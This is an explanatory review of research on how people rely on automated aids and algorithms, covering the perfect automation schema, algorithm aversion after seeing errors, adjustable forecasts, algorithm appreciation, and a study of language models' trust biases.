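The framework is less clear about rewards. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people work harder and rely less on automation when success matters a lot, so disuse may be the main danger in combat. They cite interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But in the same report, they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the coupon experiments. Both predictions are plausible, because higher stakes could make people put more effort into doing the task themselves or more thought into whether to leave it to the automation. The framework doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

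### The perfect automation schema

The bias toward automation makes the 2002 result harder to explain. If students thought machines were better than people, and relied on whichever seemed better, they should have disused the machines less. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a *perfect automation schema*, a belief that machines make almost no errors. A person expects another student to miss some soldiers, so one more miss changes little. A miss by a machine contradicts this belief, so it counts heavily against the machine.

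The 2002 article describes this as an assumption that would explain the gap between what students reported and what they did, so the gap can't also serve as independent evidence for it.

High expectations alone do not produce the gap. Suppose students give their initial expectation as much weight as experience with 20 pictures, and then see their aid make 30 mistakes on 200 pictures. For the machine, the expected 7.1% error rate adds 1.4 mistakes, for a total of 31.4 in 220, or 14.3%. For the human aid, the expected 23.1% adds 4.6 mistakes, for a total of 34.6 in 220, or 15.7%. The machine did worse than the students expected and the human did better, but their estimated error rate is still slightly lower for the machine. More experience brings the two estimates closer together without reversing their order.

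The schema can explain a reversal only if it includes a belief that gives a machine's errors extra weight. Suppose someone thinks there is an 86% chance that the machine works perfectly and a 14% chance that it is broken and only guessing. This person expects it to be right 93% of the time, the figure the students gave. After a single error, the machine can't be perfect, so it must be broken, and its expected accuracy drops to 50%. A human aid's expected accuracy, starting at 77%, would fall very little after one error.

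The students had been told in their instructions that the machine was imperfect, so few can have literally believed it was perfect. But a milder belief, that a machine either can do a task or can't, would have a similar effect.

Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire that separates high expectations of automation from all-or-none beliefs, the view that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a later paper on another questionnaire, reports that the two were only weakly related. Only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted how much people's trust fell after automation made errors. This fits the calculation above and supports one part of the schema, but it concerns how people differ in their trust. It doesn't show that all-or-none beliefs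 make people choose a human aid over a machine.

### The aid's answer before or after the decision

In another of the soldier-detection experiments, students saw the contrast detector's answer before giving their own. They erred more often when the aid was wrong (.27) than when it was right (.13). Dzindolet and colleagues took the first figure as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and concluded that students misused the aid more than they disused it. Students who saw the answer afterwards had mostly bet on themselves, so the researchers argued that people rely too much on a machine when they see its answer first and too little when they don't.

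People may accept a machine's answer because it saves them the effort of looking further. In an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots without the aid. But a higher error rate when an aid is wrong doesn't show misuse, because even an ideal user would make more errors then.

We can estimate how far the students moved their cutoffs. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated the error rates from the students' confidence ratings. Take a random picture with a soldier and a random picture without one, both from the cases where the aid was wrong. A rate of .27 means that about 27% of the time, the student was more confident of a soldier in the empty picture. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a rate of this kind depends on the average gap between the student's judgements of the two kinds of picture:

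gap = −√2 × z(error rate)

This gives a gap of 1.59 standard deviations when the aid was right and 0.87 when it was wrong. A correct answer widens the gap to d′ + 2*s* and a wrong answer narrows it to d′ − 2*s*, where *s* is how far the student's cutoff moves after the aid's answer. Solving the two equations gives d′ = 1.23 and *s* = 0.18.

The experiment closely matched the conditions in which the ideal shift is easiest to calculate. About half the pictures contained a soldier, and the students were told that both kinds of error were equally serious. The next table compares a student who shifts by 0.18 with an ideal user of the same sensitivity, who would be right 73.1% of the time without the aid.

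| Reliability of the aid | Ideal shift | Right with a shift of 0.18 | Right with the ideal shift | Right by always copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 73.9% | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 0.89 | 75.7% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 1.79 | 77.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

On this estimate, the students relied on the aid too little in all three conditions. This made little difference with the 60% aid, but they would have done much better to copy the 90% aid. If we instead treat .27 and .13 as ordinary shares of wrong answers, the shift is 0.26, which is about right for the 60% aid but still far too small for the other two.

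The estimate is rough because it relies on averages, which could hide some students who followed the aid blindly and others who ignored it. It also assumes that students reacted about equally to all three aids. The report found that reliability made no difference, which suggests that they did. Finally, the estimate assumes that the pictures the aid got wrong were no harder for students than the rest. If they were harder, that explains part of the difference in errors, and the aid influenced students even less than estimated. The estimate does fit earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, in which people moved their cutoffs in the right direction after an aid's answer, but less far than the ideal user would.

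A simpler comparison supports the same view. Someone who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid would repeat at least half of its mistakes. The students repeated far fewer, although someone who is right 73% of the time should side with a 90% reliable aid in well over half of their disagreements.

The contrast between "before" and "after" is also weaker than it looks, because the experiments measured different things. Students who saw the answer first made about 200 separate decisions and could use the aid in each. Students who saw it afterwards could not revise any answer, and made a single choice for a reward. That choice brought in the motives these students described, such as wanting to earn the coupons themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect. A direct test would give everyone the same aid and reward, let everyone make a final decision on each picture,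 and vary only whether they had to give an initial answer before seeing the aid's.

### Explaining why an aid errs

If people lose trust in a machine after an error because they take the error as a sign that it doesn't work, explaining why such errors happen might preserve some of that trust. A student who knows that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a person has another explanation for a false alarm. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues examined this in three further studies with Cameron University students, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003).

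*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) summarises other researchers' findings on students who used an aid to spot soldiers. At first, the students expected the aid to do better than they would, even though they knew it wasn't perfect. When they believed they had spotted a soldier that the aid had missed, they lost trust in it and underused it, despite having been told that it would outperform them. Students who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more.

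But the explanation didn't help students tell a good aid from a poor one. They relied on both equally, and so relied on the poorer one too much. This makes sense, because the reason for an error doesn't show how often errors occur. Knowing that shadows confuse the detector could help someone decide which alarms to doubt, but they also need its error rate to know how much to rely on it overall. Swanson reports that students relied on the aid more when they learned how well they and the aid had each performed.

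The loss of trust after a visible miss can also be explained without the schema. People notice a machine's mistakes most easily on pictures they find easy themselves, and they may reasonably wonder whether a machine that misses an obvious soldier can find a hidden one. That inference may be wrong, since the pictures that are hard for a detector that looks for contrasts may not be the ones that are hard for people, but it doesn't depend on expecting perfection. The schema is needed only if people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistakes.

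### Later tests

Researchers still use the schema to explain why people often underestimate the reliability of good but imperfect aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how reliability and task difficulty affect people's use of aids, suggests it as a possible reason. Direct comparisons between human and machine advisers give the schema less support.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and, at the same time, from what they believed was another person. They heavily underused both advisers. People can therefore neglect good advice from either source, as the students at Cameron did when they preferred their own answers to those of either aid.

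Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, tested whether the schema extends to newer technology. They ran three experiments, set in loan assignment, X-ray evaluation and the process industry. They varied whether participants received support from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human, and examined how participants responded to a failure. The schema did not hold in the loan task, so they moved on to a task more like the visual detection task in which earlier researchers had found it. One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to be right every time about a question with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph contains a soldier, but expect less of it when the question is whether someone should receive a loan.

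The choice of human adviser matters too. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) describe the evidence as contradictory and report an online experiment designed to find out why. Participants worked on simulated medical X-rays with support described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. In the soldier-detection experiments, the only human aid was the previous participant, another student with no special training, so the modest 77% that students expected may reflect their opinion of novices rather than of people in general.

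## Algorithm aversion: losing confidence in a machine after seeing it err

If people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, those who have watched a machine work should be less willing to use it than those who haven't. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in 2015 in five studies with 2,367 participants. In each study, participants had to bet on either a human or a statistical formula, called the model, which predicted better than people did.

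### The two tasks and the bet

In three of the studies, participants played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts from a real former student's application, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality, and predicted the student's percentile within the class on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years later. Participants knew that the model used the same eight facts and drew on the records of hundreds of earlier students.

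The other two studies used a more predictable outcome. Participants estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by the number of departing airline passengers in 2011. They saw how many major airports the state had and how it ranked on population, number of counties, household income and spending on domestic travel.

Each study had two stages. The first was unpaid practice, with 15 forecasts in the student task and 10 in the airline task. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

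- The human group made forecasts and saw the true answer after each one.
- The model group saw the model's forecasts and the true answers.
- The model-and-human group made forecasts and then saw their own answer, the model's answer and the truth together.
- The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whose forecasts would earn them money in the second stage. The choice applied to all ten forecasts in the student task and to the single forecast in the airline task. Participants who chose the model still had to make their own forecasts, so choosing it saved them no effort.

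The standard rule in the student task paid a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The airline task paid a dollar for the exact rank and 15 cents less for each rank of error, so a forecast seven ranks off earned nothing. Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human group and compared three payment rules. One paid $10 for an average error of up to 4 percentiles and a dollar less for each additional 4 percentiles. At the average errors in that study, this rule pays $5 for the model's forecasts and $3 for the participant's.

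| Study | Task | Participants | Human rival | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 361 | The participant | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Students | 206 | The participant | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airlines | 410 | The participant | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airlines | 1,036 | The participant | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
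| 4 | Students | 354 | An earlier participant | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The table shows errors in the paid stage. Across both stages, people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

The student task was very hard. If the true percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answers 50 every time misses by 25 on average. The participants did slightly worse than that, and the model did slightly better. Anyone who watched the model predict students' percentiles saw it make many large mistakes.

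### What people chose

Four of the studies compared people who had seen the model's forecasts with people who hadn't. In all four, those who had seen them bet on the model less often. Seeing the human's forecasts, which had larger errors, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

Participants who had seen both records were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of these 741 people (83%) had seen it make the smaller average error. The share varied between tasks, and the published test statistics imply that it was about 68% in Study 1 and 93% in Study 3a. So about a third of those who saw both records in Study 1 had seen themselves do at least as well as the model, which gave them some reason to trust their own judgement over the model's.

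Dietvorst and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without these people. Participants who had seen the model win still chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform. The difference was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a (p = .111), where chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. In Study 3b, which repeated Study 3a with two and a half times as many people, the difference was clear (p = .002). The researchers ran Study 3b because some similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results.

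The effect seems smaller in the airline task. The link between seeing both records and betting on the human has a strength of about 0.38 in Study 1, but only 0.12 in Study 3a and 0.15 in Study 3b. These figures are calculated from the published statistics, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. One explanation is that people gave the record some weight, and were less put off when the model made half as much error as they did. But the airline studies also recruited online rather than in a laboratory and paid much less, so the difference may have other causes.

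Aversion also appeared weaker in Study 4, where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Each participant saw the same information as one participant from Study 1 and could bet on that person's forecasts instead of the model's. The link was about 0.23, and people chose the model more often overall than in Study 1. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace, but they warn that this comparison is between two separate experiments. Some aversion remained even when participants' own forecasts were not at stake, so a preference for one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

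### Confidence in the model and in the human

After choosing, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares those who had seen neither record with those who had seen both.

| Study | Model, neither seen | Model, both seen | Human, neither seen | Human, both seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| 3a (airlines) | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
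| 3b (airlines) | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 4 (students, stranger) | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Seeing the model perform significantly lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

Lower confidence doesn't fully explain the bets. In Study 3b, people who had seen both records still had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. The model was the majority choice only among people who were more confident in it than in the human.

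Dietvorst later suggested that this lopsided rule arises because people treat human judgement as the default, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works. In his view, they ask whether an algorithm is good enough to meet some target, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. In one of his experiments, participants who had learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed it would do better.

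Other answers in Study 3b complicate the claim that people forgive humans and not machines. Participants who had seen neither record expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 16.7. The true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. Those who had seen both records expected 15.8 and 8.6, about half as many in each case but still far too many. The high initial estimate for the model fits the perfect automation schema. The schema also gives extra weight to a machine's errors, but on this measure expectations of the model were not proportionally lower after participants saw it err than their expectations of themselves.

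### Is it a mistake to switch?

Many researchers assume that algorithm aversion is irrational. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, for example, describes it as a systematic departure from rational decision-making. This is true of the people in these studies only if the model was better, they had reason to know it, their loss of confidence did not justify the switch, and they wanted the most accurate forecasts or the largest bonus.

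The model clearly was better. Participants in every group of every study would have earned more on average by choosing it.

Whether participants could have known this depends on their group. Those in the model group had seen the model err repeatedly but had no record of their own to compare it with. In Study 1, they estimated that the model came within 5 percentiles of the truth 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time. Judging from the bonuses, the real figures were about 18% for the model and 14% for the participants. They overrated themselves, but choosing their own forecasts made sense given what they believed.

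It's harder to defend the people who had seen both records. They put the model at 37% and themselves at 32%, so on average their own estimates favoured the model, yet most of them bet against it. (They gave these estimates after betting, so the figures may not match exactly what they thought when they chose.)

People also had good reason to lose some confidence in the model. Those who had not seen it perform expected it to come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, and it did worse than that in the practice stage. We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether people lost too much confidence, because it gives how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Each possibility becomes more or less probable according to how likely it made the evidence.

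Suppose a machine is either 95% or 70% accurate and a human is either 80% or 70% accurate. For each, you are 90% sure the higher figure is correct. Then you see each make one error.

An observer might start out 90% sure that a machine is good (95% accurate) rather than poor (70% accurate). The chance that it is good and errs is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance that it is poor and errs is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. After one error, the probability that the machine is good falls from 90% to 0.045 ÷ 0.075, or 60%. The observer might also be 90% sure that a human is good, where a good human is 80% accurate and a poor one 70%. One error then lowers that probability only to 0.18 ÷ 0.21, or 86%.

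| | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the better value before the error | 90% | 90% |
| Belief in the better value after the error | 60% | 86% |
| Expected accuracy before the error | 92.5% | 79% |
| Expected accuracy after the error | 85% | 79% |

The same error lowers the machine's expected accuracy by 7.5 points and the human's by less than half a point. This difference requires no prejudice against machines, because an error is more surprising, and so more informative, when it comes from something that is probably 95% accurate. It can therefore be rational to lose confidence in the machine faster, but it isn't rational to switch to the human, because the machine is still expected to be right 85% of the time and the human only 79%.

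If both make a second error straight away, belief in the better value drops to 20% for the machine and 80% for the human. Expected accuracy drops to 75% for the machine and 78% for the human, so it would then be right to switch to the human. The example therefore doesn't show that people should always stay with a machine that starts out ahead.

But a full record also includes successes. With these numbers, each error divides the odds that the machine is the good one by six, and each right answer multiplies them by about 1.36, so six right answers make up for one error. If the machine got 13 of 15 cases right, you would be slightly more confident in it than when you started. Someone who remembers only the errors will eventually give up on any imperfect machine.

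The participants' task was less clear-cut, since a forecast can miss by a little or a lot. But those who had seen both records could compare the two sets of errors directly, and in most cases the model's were smaller.

### Repeated errors, learning and reputation

A simple count of errors may leave out sensible reasons to prefer the human. One is that a machine's errors may repeat. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so if it is wrong about one unusual applicant, it will be wrong about every applicant like that. In an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suggest that people think this way, accepting that algorithms are better on average but expecting their rigidity to cause predictable errors in particular cases.

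This is a good reason for caution if the next cases may differ from those in the machine's record. A formula that fails in fog will do badly in a foggy month, even if its yearly average is good. In the student task, however, the researchers drew the practice cases and the paid cases at random from the same pool, so the machine's record on the first was a fair guide to how it would do on the second.

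Another possible reason is that people think humans learn better than models do. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in Studies 2 to 4 to compare the two forecasters on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice (averages between 3.6 and 3.9 for these last two). *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites later work by Berger and others that also links aversion to doubts about whether algorithms learn.

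Betting on the human because people can learn makes sense only if they learn fast enough to catch up with the model. In Study 2, where everyone got feedback on 15 practice forecasts, the participants' average error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid stage, while the model's was 22.6 in both. The paid stage gave no feedback on accuracy, so there was little to learn from. An admissions officer has years to improve, but in research on clinical prediction, experience made little or no difference to accuracy.

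People at work may also override an algorithm to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen even when workers are fully rational and the algorithm is good. In the model, each worker has some private information and also sees the algorithm's signal. Low-skilled workers would forecast best by following the algorithm, but others judge their ability partly by whether they follow it, so they sometimes override it to appear more skilled. This makes their forecasts worse, though they may gain from it. Concern for reputation can't explain the bets in the 2015 studies, where nobody's job depended on looking skilled, but it could make aversion worse at work.

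### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

People may also care about something other than average accuracy. For *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12.

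Someone who is bothered less by each additional unit of error will like a forecaster whose results vary. Suppose a machine always misses by 16, while a human misses by 1 half the time and by 36 the other half. The human's average error is 18.5, which is worse. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the miss, each of the machine's misses causes 4 units of displeasure. The human's misses cause 1 or 6, for an average of 3.5, so this person will choose the human.

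The experiments support both steps of this argument. When two methods performed equally well on average, participants preferred the one with more variable results. According to Chicago Booth, they were also willing to pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being exactly right, although the alternatives offered the same expected earnings. The researchers then varied how predictable the outcome was. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but even the best strategy is rarely exactly right in less predictable tasks. Participants chose their own forecasts more often as the task became less predictable, and some did so even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

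This account doesn't fit all of the 2015 results. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, yet seeing it perform still made people less willing to bet on it. Among those who thought the model more likely to be perfect, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its forecasts and 55% if they had. People may hope to beat an algorithm with a lucky hit mainly when its forecasts are usually far from correct. Airline traffic, which the model forecast in this study, is fairly predictable. Those forecasts had a correlation of .92 with the true ranks, compared with .53 for the forecasts of students.

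Preferring variable results can be reasonable when only a near-perfect forecast is useful, because the size of the other misses then doesn't matter. But a shop that orders too much stock loses more the further off its forecast is, so its managers should care about average error. The standard payment rule in the student task favoured near hits, since it paid for forecasts within 5 percentiles and treated all larger misses alike, but the model still earned more under that rule.

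### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* summarises a review by Burton and others, which lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether giving people a little control would make them more willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

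In one experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They learned that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most of them then chose between its forecasts and their own. Among those who would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The people who could make changes also made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model.

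A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Those who chose the model didn't use the whole allowance. With a limit of 2 percentiles, they changed the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so if people mainly wanted to correct the model's errors, the limit should have mattered a great deal. They seem instead to want some say in the result, however small. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports a similar habit in other research on forecasting, where people made small adjustments to make a forecast partly their own.

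People also want a say in forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's. Both descriptions gave an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance by about the same amount in both groups, from 46% to 69% for the model's forecasts and from 21% to 41% for the participant's. With or without this permission, more people accepted the model's forecasts than the participant's.

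The adjustments often made the forecasts worse. In the first round of a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or to adjust them freely. After learning how large their errors had been, more than 80% of every group still chose to use the model in some form for a second round. In that round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who left the model's forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who forecast without the model.

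People who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to give up control later. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to do so in the first. Part of the difference may be because the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors were.

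Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same benefit with a new task. In their preregistered study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who would have had to accept its predictions unchanged (p = .003).

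Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used each fact. The graphs made little difference. Of the participants who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

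People who could not adjust the model's predictions were off by an average of 128 bicycles, compared with 110 for those who could adjust them within limits and 100 for those who could change them freely. The model's average error was about 80. Control improved results because it persuaded people to use the model, but on average they would have done better by leaving its predictions alone. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions.

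Limited adjustment is therefore a sensible compromise where people would otherwise ignore the algorithm. It is less attractive where an organisation can use the algorithm's forecast directly. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that a tight limit could stop people from making useful corrections when they have important information that the algorithm lacks.

### Replications and failures

Whether a later study confirms algorithm aversion depends partly on how it defines the term. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some researchers use it only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others use it for general disapproval of algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also distinguish "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence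 about who performs better.

The distinctive claim of the 2015 finding is about what happens after people see an algorithm make errors, so a survey in which people say they would rather have a human doctor doesn't test it. A study in which people accept an algorithm they have never seen at work is consistent with the finding, because most participants in 2015 also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance.

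Some later work supports that claim. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites 2021 research by Renier and others that found people lose trust in algorithms faster after errors, regardless of the errors' severity or context. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) also found that people relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found little aversion in an experiment on investment advice. Initial adoption was 57.7% among participants advised by an algorithm and 56% among those advised by a human, not a significant difference. After the advice failed on the seventh day, adoption was 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human, so the failure reduced adoption of the algorithm only slightly more than adoption of the human. The researchers suggest that their participants, recruited through the online platform Mechanical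 Turk, may have been unusually comfortable with technology. But Studies 3a and 3b recruited through the same platform and did find aversion, though it was weaker. Another difference is that each investor had advice from only one source, while participants in the airline studies had to choose between the model and themselves.

Researchers have also given the test to language models, which learn from human writing and might reproduce human attitudes. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, ran two experiments on eight models in mid-2024. In one, they asked the models to rate from 1 to 100 how far to trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight models rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

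The other experiment adapted the bet from 2015. Each prompt contained ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes, and instructed the model to bet $100 on one of the two forecasters. One forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better forecaster in half the trials, so a model that followed the record would have chosen the algorithm half the time. When the task was predicting student performance, the models chose the algorithm 69.9% of the time. Across all six tasks, most of the models were more likely to pick the better forecaster when it was the algorithm. This is the opposite of both what people did in 2015 and the models' own ratings.

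Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in the trust ratings was now close to zero, and the ratings favoured the algorithm more often than before. The models mostly bet on the better forecaster, with only a borderline preference for algorithms. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants, and Bo and colleagues warn that the newer models may be less suitable for this because they no longer show these human biases.

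## When people prefer the machine

Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it make errors. But before people have seen any of an algorithm's results, they tend to favour it over a human adviser. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants followed it more closely when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues called this effect *algorithm appreciation*.

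### Weight of advice

In most of the experiments, each participant made an estimate, read the advice and then made a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If their final estimate is 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so their weight on the advice is 0.45. If it is 149, they have moved 6 pounds, a weight of 0.30. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

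People give too little weight to almost all advice, whoever it comes from. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, people would generally be most accurate if they averaged their own estimate with the adviser's, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. In earlier research, they moved only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. So a weight of 0.35 on a machine's advice is a sign of distrust in machines only if people give more weight to the same advice from a human.

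The measure also covers only what people do with advice already in front of them, not whether they would seek it out. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates the two in its forecasting game. In one part the advice appears automatically, and in another players must enter a code within a time limit to get it.

### The same advice under two labels

The table shows the average weight that participants gave to the advice in five of the comparisons by Logg and colleagues.

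| Task | Participants | Human source on the label | Weight, "algorithm" | Weight, "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next chart position of ten songs | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one person would rate another as a date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, university sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
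| A further visual estimate | 671 | One person picked at random from 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The difference is small to medium in the four comparisons with a published *d* (0.33 to 0.44). In the first task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so people who followed the advice more closely also made better estimates.

Giving extra weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's isn't necessarily a bias, because people can sensibly expect more from a calculation than from one stranger's guess. In the first task, however, the algorithm was described as working from earlier participants' estimates, and the human advice was labelled as the average of such estimates. Participants still gave more weight to the algorithm, even though both labels described much the same information.

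Specialists expected the opposite result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating task to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave the human advice 0.11 less.

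People also preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two advisers directly. In the university sample, another 52 participants chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm over another participant.

### Where the effect shrinks

Algorithm appreciation was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 studies and asked 403 people to choose which estimate should determine their bonus. Participants chose before making an estimate or seeing anyone else's. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

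Participants' confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. Confidence in the human was a little higher in the group that could bet on themselves (2.86) than in the group that could bet on someone else (2.53). So some of what looks like distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. But a third of the people choosing between the model and themselves bet on themselves, even though that group had much more confidence in the model on average. They may have had other motives, like the students in the soldier-detection experiments who wanted to earn the reward through their own work.

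The effect also disappeared among professional forecasters. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 professionals in US national security, whose jobs involved more forecasting. Everyone estimated a person's weight and the probability of three events: Tesla selling more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals relied little on any advice, so their resistance was not specific to machines.

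Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals less accurate. The professionals did make worse forecasts than the online participants when given an algorithm's advice, but the advice was too inaccurate to show that they should have followed it. Researchers grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, an average of 0.68. It had given the sanctions a 12% chance, and the US imposed them two days before the deadline. Answering "50%" to all three questions would have scored 0.50. With only three events, one surprise can decide which group looks more accurate.

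### How appreciation and aversion can both hold

The experiments on appreciation and aversion differ in what participants knew about the algorithm. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen it make any errors. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen the model's record preferred it, except in the version of the airline task that Logg and colleagues reused, where they were about evenly split. The model lost support only among those who had seen its errors, which is consistent with people having a favourable first impression of it.

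The studies also differed in whose judgement the algorithm was compared with. Most of the 2015 participants chose between the model's judgement and their own, which makes people less willing to choose an algorithm, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with other people.

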